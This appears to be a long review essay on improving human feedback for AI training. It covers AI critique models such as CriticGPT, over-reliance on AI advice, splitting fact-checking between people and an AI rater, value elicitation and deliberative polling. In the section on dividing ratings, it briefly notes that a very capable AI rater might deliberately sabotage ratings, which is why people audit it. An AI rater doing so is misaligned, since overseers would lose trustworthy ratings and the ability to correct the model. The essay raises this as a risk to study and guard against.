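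Judges who were unsure at the start were also easier to correct. In the COVID-19 debates, people who began with a wrong answer ended with the right one 61.5% of the time if their initial confidence was low, and 33.3% of the time if it was high. Carro and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to be conclusive. De Neys's model would predict this pattern, since people with one dominant intuition have little reason to deliberate, and may not do so even when a debate gives them a reason. But the less confident people may have known less, in which case any new fact would have moved them further.

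The related questions came closest to testing whether people had thought about what they read. For example, a judge who read that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights had to infer that such airliners were in service before working out what kind of aircraft crashed in 2000. A clear gain on these questions would have been good evidence of reasoning, but with 89 people the experiment was too small to detect a moderate one. Repeating it with several hundred people, and giving a comparison group the same facts as a plain list, would show how much the arguments themselves contribute.

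## Does an AI's critique make people think, or think for them?

Critiques are cheaper than debates because they need only one adviser and no exchange of arguments. They usually work like this:

1. A critic model reads the question and the answer and writes down what may be wrong, usually quoting the passage each complaint refers to.
2. The person checks the complaints, drops the mistaken ones and adds any flaws the critic missed.
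3. She rates the answer.

A good critique of the tidy lisinopril answer would point out the missing kidney warning. But critics also report flaws that aren't there. If the annotator accepts every complaint without looking anything up, her rating is in effect the critic's.

### Planted flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested critiques at OpenAI. Labelers wrote down every flaw they could find in summaries of long passages, with no time limit. Some worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. Some summaries contained a planted flaw that the writer had tried to make hard to detect. The writers later judged whether the labelers' complaints were valid:

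| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of complaints that were valid barely changed, so people weren't adopting everything the model suggested. But they made more complaints, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 per summary to 0.39. They still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

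Labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, and they took about as long with the critiques as without them. They were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. The critiques may have helped them find the relevant parts of the passage, or labelers may have relied on the critiques instead of checking the passage themselves. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

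People's average rating of model-written summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when they had critiques. These summaries had no planted flaws, so it's unclear whether the lower ratings were more accurate. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can recognise some answers as poor without being able to explain why in a critique. A short list of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good.

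### Bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to a harder task. They trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticise computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so that the bugs' locations were known. Other contractors reviewed the code. In a further comparison, raters judged human and model critiques without being shown who had written them.

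The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and could run it. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people wrote shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their specialist knowledge and then by the difficulty of the bugs.

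People who edited CriticGPT's critiques covered serious problems more fully than people working alone, and about as fully as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, but more than people working alone. Making a critic more cautious also reduces false complaints, but the critic then misses more real bugs. At a similar rate of false complaints, the human–model teams were more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone, so people's editing improved the critiques more than making the critic more cautious did.

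A further test used answers from ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The difference is less impressive than it looks because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, and some reviewers may have believed a false critique.

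McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on the assisted ratings would write better code. They warn that critics could remove some human biases but introduce consistent errors of their own. Today's models are much stronger, so these experiments are a poor guide to how many bugs a current critic would find. They are more useful for showing how a critic's mistakes reach the final rating.

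### Checking the flags

Suppose a project has 100 answers, 20 of them flawed. A rater working alone catches 10 of the flawed answers and, to keep things simple, never rejects a sound one. A critic flags 18 of the flawed answers and 16 of the sound ones. The rater could reject every flagged answer, or she could check the flags first. Suppose that checking removes three quarters of the false flags but also leads her to dismiss two true ones:

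| Method | Flawed answers caught | Sound answers rejected | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Accepting every flag | 18 | 16 | 82 |
| Checking the flags | 16 | 4 | 92 |

Accepting every flag catches the most flaws but gives the fewest correct verdicts. A developer who measured only the flaws caught would think it was the best method.

The best choice also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a flaw is $w$ times as bad as rejecting a sound answer, the total harm is $2w + 16$ from accepting every flag and $4w + 4$ from checking. Accepting every flag is therefore better only when $w$ is above 6. It might be that high when the flaw is a missing drug warning, but probably not when it is a clumsy sentence.

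### Over-reliance and ways to interrupt it

Over-reliance means accepting advice without checking it, even when the advice is wrong and the person would have done better alone. One-sided advice led people to do this in the consultancy experiments. Explaining the advice doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people seldom study each explanation and instead form a general view of how competent the system is, so the mere presence of an explanation may increase their trust.

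They tried a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision as someone is making it. In hospitals, this can mean a checklist or a pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it misidentified the ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. The 199 people in the analysis each tried two designs. Some had no AI help, and some saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, with or without a note when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs worked like this:

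- People made a choice before seeing the advice and could then change it, as in the two-response design.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

These are the results for identifying the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
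| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs reduced over-reliance but didn't detectably improve overall accuracy, apparently because people rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. People with forcing designs did 19 points better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which should have raised their overall accuracy by almost five points. It rose by only one, so they must have done about five points worse on the meals where the AI was right. Both groups did worse than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

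People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who trusted and liked a system most also tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. This is a problem for anyone who chooses an annotation interface by asking annotators which they prefer.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mostly helped people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thought. When the AI was wrong, these people found the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. Among the others, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But on the simpler task of identifying the ingredient, the two groups gained about equally, 21 points and 17, so it is uncertain whether forcing helped one group more than the other. Only the people who enjoyed thinking clearly liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice.

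Later results with language models are mixed. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in images. Everyone answered alone first, then saw a model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some contexts, people grew more confident after wrongly following or rejecting advice. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing has increased people's deference to machines in some studies.

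Medicine has had mixed results too. The *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which training in biases and how to counter them helped mental health professionals diagnose written cases more accurately, and another in which training in forcing strategies didn't reduce medical students' errors. Forcing seems to make people more reluctant to accept advice. To become more accurate, they also need a way to check whether the advice is right.

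### When the model is more accurate

One proposed remedy for over-reliance is for the model to direct people's attention and leave the verdict to them. The critic would prompt a rater to check whether two drugs interact, for example, but give no score. The objection is that human revision lowers quality when the model is the better rater. In the example with 100 answers, checking was worthwhile because the critic had wrongly flagged 16 sound answers. If a better critic wrongly flagged only two, a rater who still dismissed two true flags would correct at most as many errors as they introduced.

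In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. People answered alone, questioned a chatbot for several minutes and then answered again. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. Its own answers were right exactly 75% of the time. People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, so they would have done better by copying the chatbot.

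People did more than defer to the chatbot, though. They ended with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that it had originally got wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. But the overall score implies that people also got about 100 questions wrong when the chatbot had been right.

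Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. They did better than the other half when its original answer was wrong, but their overall gain in accuracy wasn't detectably larger, and the probabilities they stated were further from the truth. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online, some with guidance from the model about what to check. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers even when these were wrong. Access to sources is therefore not enough if people mainly look for support for the model's answer.

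Recchia and colleagues also summarise a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better and increase it when the person was better. This suggests that a project should first work out which items the AI is better at than people.

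### Dividing the ratings

At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this for fact-checking. People and an AI rater judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence, took its most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. When that share was 62% or less, they used the majority verdict of several people instead. This applied to 280 sentences, about 15% of the total:

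| Who decides | Correct, all sentences | Correct, the 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People only | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people deciding the uncertain ones | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the remaining sentences and unaided people on about 82%. Having people judge those sentences too would have lowered accuracy, but having them judge only the uncertain ones raised it. The researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing how different thresholds performed, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new data.

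Jain and colleagues also tested nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. Individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations. This was the only kind of help that clearly raised accuracy. When the AI's verdict, which these raters didn't see, was right, the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but lowered it below that of unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

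This supports showing evidence without a verdict, at least on items where people are already better than the AI. But in a later round, raters with more practice were much better on their own, and the evidence no longer helped. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy. Practice may also explain some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the second figure came from a later round. A project that divides work this way has to keep measuring both raters, since either can improve.

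It is still useful to have people rate some items that the AI usually gets right, because a person who always defers to the AI can't reveal its mistakes, and training will reward those mistakes if they are consistent. Jain and colleagues add that a very capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings. People can audit the AI without rating every item. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that AI rate every item and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for kinds of items where the AI's ratings are less predictable.

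Raters are harder to compare when there is no answer key. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people rated how well AI assistants supported users' ability to make their own choices. Ratings from OpenAI's o3 model agreed more closely with the average human rating (0.583, where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual people's ratings agreed with the average of the others (0.320). Averaging several people's ratings reduces noise, so a consistent model can match the average well. The result makes o3 a good predictor of this group's ratings, but it doesn't show whether people would stand by those ratings after thinking about them.

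## Does reflection improve answers when there is no known correct one?

Some of the questions that annotators face have no known correct answer. Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that he and his wife barely speak and have two young children, and asks whether he should leave. An annotator has to choose between four replies. One tells him to go, one tells him to stay for the children, one lists considerations on both sides, and one asks what the couple have tried and whether anyone at home is afraid. If she picks "stay" within a minute but prefers the reply that asks questions after an hour's thought, has her answer improved?

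### What "better" could mean

Her new answer might be more stable, or one she would still endorse a year later. It might be better informed, if she has noticed how little the man said about his situation. It might fit her principle that adults should run their own lives. Or other people might find it easier to accept, which matters because the assistant will talk to people of many faiths and none.

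These standards can conflict. An annotator who believes that marriage is for life may choose "stay" every time, derive that answer from a principle and stand by it for decades, while many users find it unacceptable. The list of considerations would offend almost nobody, but she may think it a poor reply to someone in distress. Reading accounts by people who regret leaving and people who regret staying could make her judgment better informed but less stable.

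Anyone who builds a tool for reflection therefore has to decide what it is for. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) calls this the "goal problem". For tools meant to reduce polarisation, success means less extreme views, so the annotator's move from "stay" to the neutral list would count as progress even if she had only become afraid to take a side. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that looks for common ground, is designed to produce statements that a group will endorse together. Other systems are meant to improve individuals' moral reasoning.

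### Recording the value behind a choice

A vote for "stay" doesn't reveal whether the annotator cares most about the children, the wedding vows or the danger of a rash decision. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, devised a way to collect such reasons and combine them. They tried it with 500 people who matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each considered one of three requests, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion:

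1. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what an assistant should consider when it replies. If the participant offers a slogan, the chatbot asks about a choice she has made herself, or a person she admires, and what mattered in it.
2. The chatbot turns her answers into a "values card", a title with a short list of things to pay attention to. She can edit it.
3. She reads three stories by GPT-4 in which a fictional person stops choosing by one value and starts choosing by another.
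4. She says whether each person became wiser.
5. If most participants say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that kind of situation. The values and arrows make up the moral graph.

The annotator who chose "stay" might produce a card called "protect the children". Another person's card might be "look after the whole household", which covers the parents' safety as well as the children's. If most people think that someone who moves from the narrower value to the broader one has become wiser, the graph gains an arrow between the two cards.

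To find the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows reach it from other high-scoring values. In the standard version, with $N$ values, the score of value $v$ is

$$S(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{u \to v}\frac{S(u)}{L(u)}$$

The sum covers every value $u$ with an arrow to $v$, $L(u)$ is the number of arrows that leave $u$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. Suppose one arrow runs from "keep the family together" to "protect the children", and another runs from "protect the children" to "look after the whole household". The last two values have one incoming arrow each, so they tie on a simple count. PageRank scores "look after the whole household" about 1.4 times as high as "protect the children", because its arrow comes from a value that has an incoming arrow itself. This assumes that "wiser than" carries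 over from one step to the next. The researchers think it does for at least one step but want more evidence.

The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle, where the arrows led back to their starting point. When people saw their own value beside its neighbours in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair. In the abortion case, the researchers also tracked the value that came up most among women who had considered an abortion. As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method moves values based on relevant experience to the top, though it is a single example.

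It is harder to say whether the winning values are better. People may approve of a result because a chatbot listened to them attentively. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by showing half the participants a story with the change reversed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) later recommended the moral graph because it captures the criteria people use when they choose, rather than slogans such as "pro-choice" and "pro-life".

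People's reasons can also help a model predict their later judgments. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had 21 people judge whether a simulated apple picker behaved respectfully and nine decide what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Participants explained their views on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features they were relying on, suggested others, and asked them to respond. Afterwards, participants labelled 50 new scenarios. A model given the reflective dialogue predicted these labels 9–12% more accurately than one without it. But everyone labelled the scenarios after reflecting, so the experiment doesn't show that reflection improved their judgments, and they may have just stuck to what they had said in the dialogue.

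### Asking where a judgment comes from

If the annotator's own parents divorced when she was eight, that may have something to do with her vote. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked annotators to make such connections themselves, which they call reflexive annotating. Thirty crowdworkers went through three stages:

1. They described their ethnicity, gender and ability.
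2. They noted how each had helped or hindered them, for instance at work or in relationships.
3. They rated the fairness of a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for a beauty product. They then highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the relevant parts of their identity, and explained the link.

One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair". On reflection, she noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people. She already knew enough to see this and only needed a reason to look again. In other cases, the explanations showed why people disagreed, which ratings alone would not have done. The beauty advertisement's promise of "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" made one woman feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough.

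The process was demanding, and people spent an average of 32 minutes on two short texts. In interviews with five of them, some described painful memories or guilt about their advantages. Others responded with very little, such as the single word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases. They had no comparison group and chose texts full of cues about fairness, so simply reading the texts a second time might have produced some of the same changes.

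An annotator's personal history also doesn't show how much weight her judgment deserves. The annotator whose parents divorced may understand something about the man's children that other people miss, or she may be generalising from one family.

### Exploring other replies before settling on one

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, built an interface that shows many more than four possible replies, arranged by the decisions that lead to them. For the man's question, the first decision would be whether he wants permission, information or comfort. The next would be what harm could come from giving it to him, and later ones would settle what to say and how. These decisions form a tree, called a conceptual multiverse, which AI agents write and check against guidance from an expert. The trees for alignment questions had 394 possible answers on average.

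Five computer science graduate students tested it on requests that people are known to disagree about:

1. Each ranked four answers to one request from best to worst, which took about ten minutes.
2. They wrote a specification, consisting of the ideal answer and the factors that any good answer must get right.
3. They explored the tree for about 35 minutes and marked paths through it as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable.
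4. They revised the specification.

Two students changed their ideal answer. One had wanted a reply about skin-whitening products to lead with the harm they do, but after exploring the tree preferred a reply that explained the history and the market and asked what the person wanted to know. The other student's question was whether homosexuality is a sin. This student had wanted the assistant to find out which religious tradition the person meant, and added a neutral overview as a second ideal answer. Two others still wanted the assistant to refuse but added a reason or an offer of help, and the last kept the same answer and added three factors.

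Confidence rose for three students and fell for two. One of the two said "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident". Without a known correct answer, we can't tell whether the drop was warranted, but on a hard question it may be a good sign.

The ranking always came first and took less than a third as long, so extra time may explain some of the revisions. Ye and colleagues also relied on the students to report what had changed and why. The experiment shows that people with opinions about AI behaviour can discover considerations that a ranking task didn't raise. It is too small to show how often this happens, or whether other people would prefer the revised specifications.

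### What happens after balanced information and discussion

In deliberative polling, which James Fishkin and his colleagues developed, a sample of the public takes the same survey before and after reflecting on the issues. Between the surveys, participants read briefing materials that experts from opposing sides have vetted, discuss the issues in small moderated groups, and question panels of experts who disagree.

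Organisers have recently used the method for AI. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado took part in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which covered proposals in a Colorado law on automated decisions. The following month, 503 people in India and the United States discussed the uses of AI agents in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). The Stanford lab compared its participants with control groups, which is important because constant news about AI could also change people's opinions. If support for a rule rises by 12 points among participants and by 5 among people who only answer the surveys, the estimated effect of deliberation is about 7 points.

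Opinions moved a long way in an earlier poll, America in One Room, for which 523 Americans met in Dallas in 2019. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) reports that Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. The parties moved closer on 22 of 26 highly partisan proposals.

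Much of this change seems to have come from learning facts. Republicans learned that undocumented immigrants pay taxes and commit few crimes, and Democrats learned what the bonds would cost. These participants ended up better informed, which is a good reason to prefer their later answers. The smaller gap between the parties is weaker evidence that the answers improved, since two parties can also converge on a mistake.

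It is less clear whether such changes last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues compared participants in a weekend of deliberation with a control group about a year later, and found that the groups differed in how they intended to vote and how they did vote. They attribute this to greater political engagement. The finding doesn't establish that participants' new opinions on particular policies lasted.

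Preparing for a group discussion may improve it. In Revel's (2026) *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups, some people first thought the issue through with a chatbot that asked questions without taking a side. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of quality than those of people who hadn't reflected, and 0.27 higher than those of people who had reflected without help. These gaps are similar, so unaided reflection can't have added much. The index measures how people discuss the issue, including how they justify their arguments and treat opposing ones, not the conclusions they reach.

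More information would settle some of the annotators' disagreements about the man thinking of leaving his marriage. If he explained that the couple had tried counselling twice, few annotators would still want the assistant to recommend it as a new idea. But two people could know everything about his marriage and still disagree about how much a promise binds him.

### When giving reasons makes judgments worse

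All these methods ask people to explain themselves, which can make their judgments worse. In 1991, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The average correlation was 0.11 among students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam.

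Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people mention the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their opinion to match. A student might talk about a jam's lumps because texture is easier to describe than flavour. Similarly, our annotator might write about the children because that reason is easy to state, and overlook her impression that the man sounds frightened.

Experts are a questionable standard for taste, because nobody is wrong to enjoy a jam that experts rank low. Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem in 1993 by letting students choose a poster to take home. Students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. Analysing reasons therefore did harm whether the standard was expert rankings or people's own later satisfaction.

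Later research supports a limited version of the claim. In 1999, Halberstadt and Levine found that basketball fans predicted the results of games less accurately if they first analysed their reasons. Unlike matters of taste, these predictions could be checked against actual results. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested a bolder idea, that people make complex choices better after a distraction than after conscious thought. They found no reliable advantage for distraction in an experiment with 399 people or in a combined analysis of earlier studies. So explaining a feeling can distort it, but these findings don't justify leaving every hard choice to intuition. An interview could reduce the risk of distortion by recording the annotator's first choice before asking for reasons, and by allowing her to say that she has none.

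Another objection to deliberation is that some choices should come from the heart, because a choice someone has to reason her way to is less truly hers. Oktar and Lombrozo's *Deciding to be authentic* (2022) reports that people favour intuition over deliberation when authenticity matters. In experiments by Maglio and Reich (2019), people told to focus on their feelings while choosing saw the choice as closer to their true self and were more certain of it. The instruction produced that certainty, so a confident gut choice may not be a better guide to what the person wants.

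The objection also applies to outside help. One student who used Ye and colleagues' interface to gather material for a poem felt that the system was pushing ideas in, and wondered why anyone would write a poem about someone else's idea.

Authenticity matters more for the man than for the annotator. He may reasonably feel that he shouldn't decide whether to leave by adding up points. But the annotator is deciding how an assistant should treat thousands of people in his position, and they are entitled to reasons that don't depend on her temperament. After careful thought, she could conclude that the assistant should encourage him to listen to his feelings.

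### Is there a considered view to find?

The goal of this reflection might be Irving and Askell's ideal, reflective equilibrium, in which people's judgments and principles agree. *Justice After Identity* (2026), which draws on the philosophers John Rawls and Norman Daniels, adds that both must also agree with background theories. On this view, people's preferences count as evidence about what an AI system should do, but not as the final standard.

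The annotator might begin with the principle that an assistant should never tell anyone to end a marriage. She then imagines a woman whose husband beats her, and is sure that the assistant should urge the woman to get to safety. This judgment conflicts with her principle, so she limits the principle to cases where nobody is in danger. Then she considers that the assistant hears only one side and can't always tell whether there is danger, which is a reason for it to ask.

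The economist Robert Sugden doubts that such a process uncovers a view the person already held. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux criticise economists who assume that beneath people's biases is a rational agent with consistent preferences. They discuss a cafeteria customer whose choice between cake and fruit depends on how the food is displayed. Even with full information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, he might still want whichever is displayed more prominently. He can't work out by better reasoning which display reveals what he "really" prefers, and perhaps neither does. Likewise, even after her errors are corrected, the annotator may favour counselling when the options begin with counselling and separation when they begin with separation.

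Defenders of reflection can reply that many corrections don't depend on an inner agent. If the annotator overlooked the children, then as soon as someone mentions them, she will see that her answer is wrong by her own standards and withdraw it. Defenders can also accept that people construct their considered views instead of discovering them, since a constructed view can still be supported by reasons and withstand objections. But if two sequences of reasonable questions would lead the annotator to construct different views, there is no single fact about what she would think after reflection, so an AI system can't be trained to predict it.

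Klingefjord and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking participants only whether one change of values was a gain, rather than asking for an endpoint. They leave a conflict unresolved when people can't agree on a value that reconciles the two sides.

Another objection is that a person's views can be consistent and still mistaken. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that a gambler may believe black is due after a run of red and also hold a general principle that supports this belief. Considering background theories helps in this case, because probability theory contradicts him, but questions about marriage have no equivalent theory that everyone accepts. *Justice After Identity* warns that a single moderate answer can hide clusters of people with incompatible values. If reflection leaves one group committed to the vow and another to personal freedom, recording both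 positions is more accurate than training the assistant on a compromise that neither group holds.

### The designer's influence

If the order of questions can change someone's conclusion, the person who writes the questions has a good deal of power over it. Every method here involves choosing questions and their order. Arzberger and colleagues had workers think about ethnicity, gender and ability before judging fairness, which probably made the workers mention those subjects more in their explanations. In an interview about the marriage, people will probably express different values if the first questions are about the children than if they are about the man's unhappiness.

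Research on political persuasion gives some idea of how much an interviewer could sway people's answers. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved people by about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 21 points. Kalla finds this reassuring for democracy because chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation, but it is less reassuring for elicitation projects, which pay people to have a focused conversation about one question. An interviewer that is meant to be neutral should have a much smaller effect than one that argues, but people would encounter any slant in its questions in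 a setting that favours persuasion.

Designers can reply that no neutral alternative exists. In a quick vote between four replies, the choice and order of the replies also steer people, who have less chance to notice. Designers can also limit their influence, as deliberative polls do by having people on opposing sides of the issue vet the briefing materials. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing GPT-4's stories with participants' real accounts of how their values changed.

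A project can also measure how much its interview influences people's answers. Suppose it randomly assigns people to two interviews about the marriage that cover the same points in opposite orders. Before the interviews, 50% of each group want the assistant to ask questions first. Afterwards, 72% of one group and 70% of the other do. The order made little difference, so the rise probably reflects something in the considerations themselves. If the figures were 72% and 45%, the difference would mostly reflect the script. This test can't detect a slant that both versions share, such as a consideration that neither mentions, so people with different views on marriage should write the interviews.

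## Can cheap fast answers be used to estimate expensive slow ones?

An hour's interview or a weekend of discussion costs far too much to repeat for every item in a training dataset. A developer could instead collect many fast answers and a few slow ones, and use the slow ones to learn how far to trust the fast ones. Fast answers are sometimes almost free. Evans and colleagues give the example of a student looking for a lecture on YouTube. Clicks and likes record what people thought at a glance, but the student would rather have the opinion of someone who had checked the lecture's sources. Viewers notice bad sound immediately, but they find plausible mistakes only if they check carefully.

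### Predicting what a person will think later

Evans and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks. In Fermi comparisons, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They could break the problem into parts but couldn't look anything up. In the other task, they could search the web to judge whether claims by American politicians and journalists were true. Verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact served as ground truth.

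Volunteers gave three probabilities in a row for each question, with successive time limits of 15, 60 and 180 seconds for Fermi comparisons and 30, 90 and 360 seconds for political claims. In the Fermi task, 619 people made 18,577 judgments, and in the political task, 594 people made 7,974.

The researchers then asked algorithms to predict the slow answer a particular person gave, whether or not it was correct. If $h(q,u)$ is the slow probability that person $u$ gave for question $q$, and $\hat h(q,u)$ is the prediction, the error over a test set $T$ is

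$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(q,u)\in T}\big[h(q,u)-\hat h(q,u)\big]^2$$

To imitate a project that can afford few slow answers, they also hid most of the slow answers from the training data. The heaviest masking kept the slow answer for only 3% of the pairings of a person with a question. These are some of the errors:

| Prediction | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, 3% kept | Politics, no masking | Politics, 3% kept |
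|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| The average answer people give when that is the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

(Collaborative filtering is the method that recommends films to someone from the ratings of similar viewers.)

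On Fermi comparisons, the best algorithm's error was 29% lower than the error from always answering 50%. With only 3% of the slow answers, it kept about two thirds of that improvement. On political claims, the improvement was only 10% even with all the slow answers.

The experiment provides less evidence about how well a person's own fast answer predicts her slow one, because the algorithms had to predict mostly from other people's answers. For each answer in the test set, the researchers removed that person's medium answer to the same question from the training data, and removed her fast answer 80% of the time.

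### Why the dataset disappointed its makers

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground because fast and slow answers were too alike, differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and the algorithms could make little use of the questions' wording.

*Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides from a 2017 workshop, describes an earlier pilot with paid workers in which the effect of time was easier to see. Accuracy on Fermi comparisons rose from 59% for answers given within 5 seconds to 79% for answers given within 320 seconds. On political claims, it rose from 56% within 20 seconds to 65% within 540 seconds. The slides don't make clear whether people's answers were averaged before scoring, which would make individuals look more accurate than they were. The main study allowed 15 seconds for the first Fermi answer and less time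 overall, which may partly explain its smaller differences.

More time did not always improve people's probabilities, though. In the pilot, people became much more confident as time passed but only somewhat more accurate. The squared error of their probabilities tended to fall on Fermi comparisons, but only among the more accurate people. On political claims it tended to rise, even though people were right more often. Most people also used far less time than they had. As in the experiments on reflection, time alone may not help someone who has run out of things to check. Evans and colleagues recommend tasks that need more research and in which each extra bit of work slightly improves the answer.

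*DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that average opinions quite often change substantially in deliberative polls, but individual changes may be hard to predict. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants in three large deliberative polls changed order relative to one another in their opinions, instead of simply shifting together. Adding the average shift to everyone's first answer would therefore give the correct average but wrong estimates for many individuals.

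Noise is still a serious obstacle. The typical volunteer answered only five questions, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two thirds of people were all equally accurate. More answers per person would help, as would practice questions, but people's own inconsistency limits any prediction. In the retest described earlier, people preferred the same AI answer in 68% of repeated comparisons. If a person picks her usual favourite with probability $m$ each time, her two choices match with probability

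$$m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

which equals 0.68 when $m$ is 0.8. Even a perfect model of these people could predict only about 80% of their choices. Slow answers may be steadier, but a project would have to collect some of them twice to find out.

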